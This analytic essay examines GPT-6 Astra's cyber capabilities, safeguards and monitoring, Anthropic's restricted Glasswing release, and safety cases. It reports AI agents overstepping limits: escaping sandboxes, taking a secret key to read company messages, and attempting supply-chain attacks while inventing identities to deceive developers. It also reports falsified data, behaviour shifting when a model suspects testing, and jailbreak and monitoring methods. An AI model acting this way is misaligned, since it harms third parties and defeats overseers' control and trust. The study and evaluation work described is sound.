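OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified sufficient protections. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development to comply with the framework, which is less strict than a halt. In practice, OpenAI stopped the work that failed its new controls and continued smaller-scale work that met them.

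That is defensible, because in August OpenAI had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and the halt applies to models that have reached it. However, OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it announced the rating. The framework had also promised a general standard for Critical models, but OpenAI's September documents describe only the protections it gave this particular model.

### Requirements during development

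The new rules covered the period before release, which most company thresholds barely mention. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any code a model writes and for software that a model's output could compromise. It also redesigned its networks so that a break-in to one workload or supporting service does not by itself open a route to the internet. In July, agents had escaped through a shared service of this kind. OpenAI's own models now continuously attack these boundaries in simulations to find weak points before they can be exploited.

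Sandbox Bench, one of OpenAI's new tests, shows why a single barrier would not have been enough. It contains 22 targets modelled on software that the company uses internally to run code, read files or filter outgoing traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke into 10 of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one. OpenAI could no longer count on this first layer, although the result does not mean that Astra could have escaped, because the real systems have further layers behind it.

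Encryption and tighter access controls protect Astra's checkpoints, mainly against theft. Before staff could use an Astra model as a coding agent, it had to pass an evaluation of its alignment (how well it follows its operators' intentions), and at first only a limited group could use it. Framework rules had previously included little about what a developer should learn about a model's behaviour before its own employees rely on it.

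Monitoring changed the most. OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. After the break-in, it required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and from 7 August, whenever Astra uses tools for any purpose. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine its reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

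In June, staff let the agents continue after an alert. The new rule makes stopping them the default, which is a larger improvement than faster detection.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for inference (running a model, as opposed to training it), though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The estimate excludes the cost of the delays, which OpenAI calls great but does not quantify.

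### How OpenAI reached the Critical rating

ExploitBench, one of the automated tests, contains 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 component. For each one, the agent gets the vulnerable source code, a short description, the patch that fixed it and debugging tools, and must write an exploit. A grader awards up to 16 marks per vulnerability for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the agent chooses, and combines the marks from five attempts. Astra scored 100%, even on its lowest reasoning setting.

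OpenAI does not fully trust that score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit a flaw from 2023, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this set, Astra ran its own code far more often than Sol did and used far fewer tokens. It also found the two zero-days that OpenAI later reported to V8's maintainers. The zero-days are better evidence of skill than the perfect score, because Astra couldn't have memorised flaws that nobody knew about.

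OpenAI also reran ExploitGym, the test behind the July break-in, using an 869-challenge version that keeps the agent offline. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

The expert-led tests mattered more for the rating. OpenAI gave Astra source code, common research tools, access to the web and up to 64 helper agents, and asked it to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Security experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

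After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that took control of the computer running the browser. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate attack on the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control in less than 12 hours. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had combined several vulnerabilities in the operating system attack, but the system card describes an exploit that used one.

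In Irregular's outside tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and a widely used cloud database. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Whether this meets the Critical definition depends on how strictly one reads it. The first condition rules out human intervention, but in the browser test people intervened once, to point out that the first target was too easy. OpenAI still chose the reading that took more time and money, and AISI's later Zero Energy results supported the rating.

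### The safeguards against misuse

In OpenAI's best-known safeguard result, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The company used automated attackers to write a fixed set of prompts meant to get past its models' refusals. Half of the prompts came from an attacker not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol.

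The comparison still favors Astra somewhat, because the attackers designed these prompts to defeat earlier models. Astra also refused less often in cyber than in the test's other four categories, where its refusal rates were between 94.7% and 98.3%. If each prompt has an 8.5% chance of working and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five has about a 36% chance of at least one success. But the test covers only the model's trained refusals, and in normal use an attacker would also have to get past classifiers and account monitoring.

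OpenAI tested the whole system separately. Four private firms, which had more information about the safeguards than an ordinary user has, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of this search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. This suggests that finding such jailbreaks takes a lot of effort, but OpenAI does not estimate how long a skilled outsider would need. In offline tests, the monitor that reads conversations for misuse performed only about as well as it had for GPT-5.5, a less capable model.

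Much of the protection against attackers therefore depends on who the user is. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (one that demonstrates that a flaw is real) on an ordinary account, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Even with Blue, it completed only 3.5% of OpenAI's most advanced attack requests, but the 92% figure shows that Blue still offers substantial offensive help, so a stolen Blue account would be useful to an attacker.

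### Decoys and 54,000 ordinary tasks

OpenAI used the decoy test to check whether Astra would repeat what agents had done in July. For the hardest ExploitGym problems, OpenAI planted a second copy of the answer in services around the target. Getting that copy required a separate break-in, about as difficult as one of the benchmark's easier problems. OpenAI expected a well-behaved agent to understand that these services were off limits, however often it failed at the assigned task.

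Sol, running without its production safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort, made a serious attempt on the decoys in about 56% of runs, and in 59.6% in a slightly updated version of the test later that month. Astra made no attempt in either version and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of cases. OpenAI built the test after the July incident. Astra's training penalised cheating in general but did not include decoys of this kind, which makes its result more impressive. But the test covered only two planted services, and Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the task was deliberately impossible. On 9 September, six days after release began, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that a lack of failures in such tests does not establish reliability elsewhere.

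Astra's other results were better than Sol's but not perfect. In a test of everyday, mostly low-stakes tasks, Astra tried to get around warnings and access errors in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

For a broader comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had both models produce a new one, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

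Astra received 34 flags at level 3, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. With 107 flags in total, a split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which covers actions that form part of a wider plan. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user had asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's messages. The monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which is a concern in a model that can break into networks.

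The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge had to pick the real conversation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, and Sol in 2.8%. When all tasks in which either model showed such signs were excluded, Astra still had 57% fewer flags than Sol, about the same gap as before.

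### AISI's 499 challenges

Before release, AISI tested whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people install. It gave Astra simulations of difficult cyber challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other models imitated all the tools, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system.

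Astra did so in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope. Some of the agents invented identities to deceive developers or made useful contributions first to win their trust. When AISI's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27%). In the runs most likely to go wrong, it always considered the limits of its task in its reasoning.

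OpenAI published these findings in its system card, where it also acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessors'.

### How both sets of results can be true

Most of the tasks in OpenAI's simulation gave Astra no reason to attack anyone, while AISI built every scenario around a temptation. If one in 190 ordinary tasks offered a temptation as strong as AISI's, and Astra misbehaved seriously in 12% of those, its overall rate of serious misbehaviour would be about 0.06%, the rate OpenAI measured. The one-in-190 figure is invented, but the example shows that Astra could have a very low average rate and still have a high rate in the rare cases that matter most.

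The contrast with the decoy test is harder to explain, because both tests used very hard cyber tasks and left the agent partly to judge which targets were off limits. One difference is that the decoys were services close to the assigned target, the kind of infrastructure that agents attacked in July, while the off-limits targets in AISI's test belonged to strangers on the internet. Astra may have learned to leave nearby infrastructure alone without learning to do the same for an open-source project. The drop from 60 to 2 suggests that it follows a stated limit much more reliably than one it has to infer.

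Astra may have behaved differently in both tests because it suspected it was being tested. It often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can get hurt, AISI's 12% overstates the danger. If it left the decoys alone because it suspected a trap, OpenAI's zero understates the danger. AISI could not yet tell how far this suspicion affected Astra's actions. Even a model that attacks only when it believes nobody can get hurt could do harm if it is mistaken, as Mythos 5 was in July when it persuaded itself that real targets were simulated and attacked them.

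Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into the same problem during its three days with a near-final version of Astra. In one task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% and 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

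OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the 54,000 tasks largely from the models' reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the fall in flags may also be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This probably does not explain the whole fall, since many level 3 cases involve visible actions such as disabling a security control.

OpenAI's general claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol also depends on the test. The system card has no figure for Sol in AISI's supply-chain scenarios. In AISI's later set of 100 scenarios, Astra tried to deliver malicious code far more often than Sol. Sol, the older model, may therefore be safer than Astra for the behaviour closest to the July incidents.

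### Whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk

OpenAI's framework allows the release of such a model only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't give a probability or a pass mark. OpenAI lists kinds of claims that a developer could make about malicious users and about a misaligned model, though a safety argument need not rely on all of them. The table compares Astra's published evidence with each kind of claim.

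| Claim in the framework | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users cannot get the dangerous help | Refusal of 91.5% of jailbreak prompts; no serious jailbreak from four outside firms | OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks, which it then addressed |
| Monitoring stops misuse in time | Checks on conversations and whole accounts | Misuse monitor about as good as GPT-5.5's |
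| Users with more access will not cause severe harm | Identity checks and account security | Blue users get most exploit requests completed |
| The model cannot act alone | None | The Critical rating itself |
| The model avoids harm without instructions | No attempts on decoys; half as many serious flags | Supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 simulations |
| The model follows instructions, even vague ones | Only 2 attacks in 500 when the scope was clearer | The same 60 attacks when it was not |
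| Oversight detects and prevents harm | Monitoring of nearly all tool use, inside and outside OpenAI | Reasoning is harder to monitor; harm can occur before the monitor reacts |
| The system's design keeps the model from causing harm | Isolation inside OpenAI | After release, users choose what to connect |

The argument that Astra is protected against misuse is fairly strong, since an attacker has to get past several separate safeguards. The argument that it won't take unauthorised actions is weaker, because it relies on Astra's own good behaviour, on which the evidence conflicts, and on monitoring, which OpenAI describes as a second line of defence. Outside the company, the monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action first. It can pause or end many tasks, but on some interfaces it can only send an alert.

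OpenAI's leadership and its internal Safety Advisory Group also made this judgement. They relied on a Safeguards Report. The public has only a summary of it, partly because the full text could help attackers. AISI, Irregular, Apollo and the private firms supplied evidence but had no vote. OpenAI announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient, two days before it published the detailed evidence, so nobody outside the company could challenge the argument before the decision.

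Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Astra the company's "most aligned model ever" in an interview after the launch. The most useful criticism came from the testers AISI and Apollo, which both explained why the favourable results might not carry over to real use. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) described renewed support in August for an "AI Kill Switch" bill, after Meta disclosed that one of its models, too, had hacked an outside system during a test. On the day Astra's release began, two lawmakers introduced a bill to pause AI development, though Semafor considered the bill largely symbolic.

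OpenAI can reasonably argue that it met its own test. A few attempts to insert malicious code into open-source projects would fall far short of what the framework counts as severe harm, and Sol, which went for the decoys in more than half of the runs, was already on sale to the public. But Sol was much less able to finish a serious attack, and malicious code in a widely used package can spread much further than its author planned. The evidence supports a release with close monitoring and clear limits on scope, but outsiders can't use it to check whether the remaining risk is small enough, because OpenAI never stated how small the risk had to be.

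### GPT-6.2 Astra and the promised revision

Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that OpenAI pulled the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1, at the end of September over security worries. OpenAI released the next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November without a phased start. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that it became available that day in ChatGPT Work, in Codex and to developers.

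A faster release can be reasonable, because the framework allows OpenAI to reuse safeguards it has already tested, and by November the company had ten weeks of experience with Astra in public use. But AISI published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model became available to all subscribers, so outsiders did not know until then how much more cheaply and reliably it could attack a network than the first Astra.

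OpenAI rated the first Astra by the 2025 definition, despite its promises to revise the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still sorts its evaluations under the High and Critical levels, so any revision since then has kept those levels.

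## Whether holding models back helps defenders, April to December 2026

Staged release is based on the assumption that a delay gives defenders time they can use. Anthropic acted on that assumption in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing. Eight months later, there is a little evidence about how quickly attackers are catching up and much more evidence that people are slow to fix software.

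### Attacker time and defender time

Holding a model back protects an organisation against a flaw only if defenders can find the flaw, confirm it, write a fix and install it before attackers have a model as good as the one held back. Otherwise the flaw is still open when attackers get a tool that can find it.

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. The early end of that range is 2 December. If both times start on 7 April, when Anthropic gave its partners access, A is 239 days. For defenders, Anthropic's disclosure policy sets a 90-day window for maintainers, according to press coverage reposted by longform.social. Installing the fix then takes a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to a Moody's report covered in *Exploited Flaws Typically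 Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

Those two steps take 177 days, which leaves 62 days to find and confirm the flaw. So somebody had to report it by 8 June for a typical organisation to be safe in time. If rivals need the full 12 months, the deadline moves to 7 December.

Many of Anthropic's reports missed the first date, and nearly all met the second. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 reports by 22 May, according to a copy of its dashboard posted by Openwall (2026). More than half of the roughly 5,100 it had sent by November went out after early September. Whether most reports were on time therefore depends on a forecast that nobody can check yet. Even the second date is generous to defenders, because half of all cases take longer than the median, and organisations have most reason to hurry over flaws that attackers are already using.

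### How soon attackers get an equal model

Within weeks of Project Glasswing's launch, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release, and it roughly matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes a similar result from ExploitGym's developers. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of the 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 for 120 and GPT-5.4 for 54. Every other combination of model and agent software managed fewer than 15. In May, then, two companies were far ahead of the rest in this skill.

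A criminal would still have had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, as AISI's experts did in six hours. Any group that matched them and avoided OpenAI's account monitoring would have had help close to Mythos level by the spring. For that group, A was measured in weeks.

Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, matter more in the long run. The evidence on how far they trail in cyber capability is indirect. In the spring, Just Security wrote that Chinese companies had repeatedly matched leading American models within months, partly by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon case, but those flaws were easy to find, so the result doesn't show how it would do on harder ones.

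None of this is a score on a cyber range. "Within months" could mean three months or nine, and in the example above that difference determines whether most of the fixes arrive in time.

Attackers can also avoid the wait by taking or buying access to a closed model. The group that got into Mythos Preview through a contractor had access the day it was announced, so A was zero for them. Other people now trade in access to commercial models, which played a part in the attacks that followed.

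### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks by AI agents. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used agentic frameworks, software that lets a model carry out many steps of an attack. Security testers had written these tools for authorised work. Attackers ran them on cheap open-weight models, or on commercial models through illegal resellers.

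The Centre judged that the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run. It also judged that they exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, although the Centre warned that later tools might be stealthier.

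On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of largely automated campaigns, running since at least October, against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. (A Trump administration order tells federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

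Neither warning includes a count of incidents, so the size of the rise is unclear. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that the FBI named no victims and that people still chose the targets. It also gives figures for Artex, the framework that attracted the most attention. Artex appeared in July as an open-source security testing tool, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub on 8 October, but a search of web data up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers, but taking down a tool that people had already copied clearly did not stop its spread.

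The comparison of A and D does not account for these attacks, because it assumes that attackers need a model equal to the best one. A much weaker model is enough to exploit a forgotten password or a missing update. Neither holding back Mythos Preview nor patching an obscure zero-day could have prevented such attacks.

The lack of novel attacks is harder to interpret. Restriction may have kept the strongest abilities away from criminals, or criminals may have had so many easy targets that zero-days weren't worth the money. Agencies also learn only about attacks that somebody detects, and a group with a new method would probably try harder to hide.

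### Finding flaws became easier than fixing them

Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source part of Glasswing on a dashboard, and lists individual flaws in a ledger.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,083 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |

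VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the best-known criticism of these results, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked fixed. Most damagingly, VulnCheck found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

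That figure is probably misleading. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's review against the dashboard, which counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. By that count, fixes rose by 208 in the same two months. The figure of 15 therefore reflects how Anthropic updates its ledger more than how fast maintainers work. Cornelißen adds that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

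The dashboard showed that by November maintainers had still patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and that most of the 37,966 candidates had never been reported to a maintainer. Some of the delay is unavoidable, since many reports were only weeks old.

Checking candidate vulnerabilities takes up much of the time. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, leaving the maintainers to check them.

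Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects may get better results, but severity ratings were too high elsewhere as well. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

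Writing the fix is also hard to automate. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws. Both models had the looser safeguards that vetted defenders get. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches met both conditions. Many closed only some of the routes, or passed the tests without removing the cause. The sample is small and the flaws were difficult, but they include the kind that defenders most need to fix correctly.

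Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's own small project confirmed each of its 120 findings before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Checking 37,966 candidates this way would be slow.

Large software companies fix flaws much faster than volunteers do. Microsoft patched more than 1,400 in October 2026, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total to more than 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier it had averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI for the increase.

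Its customers then have to install the updates, and many companies test each one first in case it breaks something else. Publishing a fix also starts a second race, between customers installing it and attackers using it to find the flaw. Of the exploitation seen in the third quarter of 2026, 71% began within a week of the flaw's disclosure, according to research by the security firm Rapid7 covered in Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. An organisation that takes the median 87 days to patch is exposed for most of that time. On 1 December the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

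### Most flaws never matter to attackers

Counts of flaws exaggerate both the danger and the benefit of fixing them, because real attacks concentrate on a small subset, as *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found. By mid-October 2026, CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities that year, while Microsoft had patched more than 4,000. Of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two, or 0.45%. Just Security put the historical share of all discovered flaws that are exploited at 5 to 6%.

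These percentages allow a rough estimate of how many of Glasswing's 629 open-source fixes closed a flaw that attackers would have exploited. At 0.45%, the number is about three, and at 6% it is about 38. Both are far below 37,966, but one exploited flaw in widely used software can affect thousands of organisations.

The historical share of flaws that attackers exploit may also be a poor guide. Attackers have ignored most flaws partly because turning one into a working exploit takes an expert's time. If a model can do that work cheaply, many of the flaws they ignored may become worth exploiting. The attacks reported in the autumn used familiar weaknesses, so they show no sign of this yet.

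### The case against restriction

In July, Hugging Face's responders tried to use leading commercial models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. The responders then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on their own computers. They did not yet know who the intruder was, but observed that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while filters had blocked their own work.

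Vetted access is supposed to cover such cases, but a company that discovers an intruder at the weekend can't wait for its application to be processed. Anthropic now aims to process applications for its lowest tier within two days, which would still have been too slow at Hugging Face, where the agents took control of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Restriction also takes tools from defenders who already depend on them. During the June recall, more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the US government that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told the outlet that defenders were already running out of time to prepare and that the recall left them with less.

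The benefits go first to large firms. Just Security expected that organisations without access to the strongest models might move their systems to a few big companies with access. That could make the organisations safer, but it would also make those few companies responsible for much of the internet's security, so a serious failure at any one of them would affect far more people.

Finally, restrictions affect only people who obey them or have no alternative. Once an open-weight model is as good as a closed one, a filter on the closed model mainly hinders defenders. The autumn attackers were already using open-weight models, and Willison argued in July that the limits on closed models risked making people less safe. Anthropic holds details of thousands of flaws that it has not reported, and VulnCheck asked in June how many of those flaws attackers would find and exploit first. On this view,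 restrictions slow the people who could fix the flaws, so the flaws stay open.

Part of this case is very strong, but it treats filtering released models and withholding more capable ones as a single policy. Hugging Face's trouble came from filters on models in general release, not from the withholding of Mythos Preview. A developer could let ordinary models analyse past attacks while still reserving its best exploit-writing model for vetted users. The Hugging Face episode is a good reason to build filters that allow such analysis, but a weaker reason to release every model.

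Small organisations also get protection through software updates, which the objection about them leaves out. A school that will never have access to Mythos still benefits when Microsoft or a browser maker uses it to fix a flaw, provided the school installs the update.

Wider access might not have produced more fixes, either. Maintainers were already short of time, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Thousands more people searching the same projects would have sent them more reports, many duplicates. The best counterargument is that maintainers could have searched and checked their own code, which they know better than anyone. Anthropic's free scanner now lets them do that, but it arrived in October, six months after the large companies got access.

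### What priority access fixed

Supporters of restriction reply that even a few months of priority access improved software that nearly everyone uses. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical, many of them in products that other companies depend on. Hundreds of open-source projects received reports, and maintainers released fixes for at least 629 flaws before any open-weight model was known to match Mythos Preview.

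This reply gets the direction of the effect right but is vague about its size. The figure of 10,000 counts flaws found, not fixed, and severity ratings were often too high in the open-source part of the programme. Partners' fixes could be the largest benefit, because a company like Microsoft can repair its own code and send the update to hundreds of millions of machines, but outsiders can't count those fixes.

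The most striking early success came without restricted access to Mythos Preview. A month before Glasswing began, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Opus 4.6 was a weaker model, but Anthropic worked closely with Mozilla, which had engineers ready to check and fix what it found. Some of Glasswing's benefit may likewise have come from organised help for maintainers, which Anthropic could have provided without withholding Mythos Preview from others.

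### No comparison without restrictions

Priority users found flaws much faster than people could confirm and repair them, but their work made some widely used software safer. Criminals still increased their use of AI agents, with models whose release was not restricted. Nobody can say how many attacks the restrictions prevented, because there is no way to observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

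A before-and-after comparison doesn't settle whether holding models back helps defenders. Scroxton (2026), in *Established enterprise patching models dead in the water, says report*, reports that discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities were already rising sharply before Mythos Preview appeared. Microsoft credits AI in general for its larger batches of patches, so the increase can't be attributed to Glasswing. The restriction was also partial from the start, as GPT-5.5 went on sale within weeks and Fable 5 was released behind filters in June.

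Duplicate reports are weak evidence that other researchers were finding the same flaws. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in its ledger as duplicates, and in September Garrity had found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Some duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeats. But where other researchers found the same flaw independently, an attacker could have found it too, which makes an early fix more valuable. Somebody else might also have fixed the flaw without Glasswing, which makes the programme's contribution smaller.

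Comparing A and D suggests that a delay helps most where D is short. Browsers, phones and cloud services have paid engineers and update automatically, so D can be a matter of weeks, and a head start of even three or four months probably protects many of their users. For a hospital device that no longer receives updates, D has no end, and holding a model back only postpones the risk. Much open-source software falls in between, and an extra month of restriction helps it little unless somebody also pays people to check the reports and write the fixes.

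## What evidence each move should require

Each stage of restricted release ends with a decision to let more people use the model or to give it access to more important machines. Industries such as nuclear power support comparable decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers maintain the document from the start of a system's development until they take the system out of service. For a cyber-capable agent, this would mean writing a new case for each stage of release and reviewing it whenever the model, its safeguards, its users or its targets change.

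AI developers have not yet reached the standard of a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star", but argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a requirement that would apply well before release.

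### Safe because it fails

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) showed how a developer could write a safety case about cyberattacks. In their template, the developer argues that the model is unable to add unacceptable risk, even without safeguards. They chose this inability argument because it was the simplest and because developers already relied on it, often without saying so.

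The argument begins with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The model would be dangerous if it made this person as effective as a security apprentice. Developers examine the easiest scenarios first, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with anything harder.

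Testers can't have a novice attack a real power station, so they use capture-the-flag challenges as proxy tasks. They measure how well novices and apprentices do with only an internet search, then check whether the model raises a novice's score to the apprentices' level. If it doesn't, they infer that it wouldn't help a novice attack the power station either. The developer repeats this for each scenario and concludes that the model is safe to deploy, at least with respect to familiar kinds of attack.

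Goemans and colleagues list several ways the inference could fail. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly. A government with a private collection of vulnerabilities might train the model further than the testers could. The model might also underperform on purpose, which they considered very unlikely for the models of 2024. They left unfamiliar attacks out of the testing because these may be impossible to foresee. Instead, the developer would watch for such attacks after release and keep an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

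This argument was sensible in November 2024 because no model could complete an expert-level challenge. After the Zero Energy results, nobody can claim that a model like Astra is unable to turn a novice into an apprentice, so the template fails at its first step. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and concludes that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems. The argument remains useful for weaker models.

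### Four arguments for a capable model

A developer that admits its model is dangerous has to argue that the danger won't lead to harm. It can claim that the safeguards hold, that the agent stays within scope, that the model adds little to what attackers already have, or that people can detect and reverse any harm.

**The safeguards hold.** The evidence for this is how much effort skilled people need to get past them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search for each model and type of misuse. Where the search found none, the paper gives a statistical lower bound on the cost. A cost is easier to use than a success rate, because a developer can compare it with what a criminal might earn. But the bound depends on the search, and a skilled person may find a cheaper method. FAR.AI also found that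 safeguards vary greatly between companies, so an attacker who fails with one model can move on to another.

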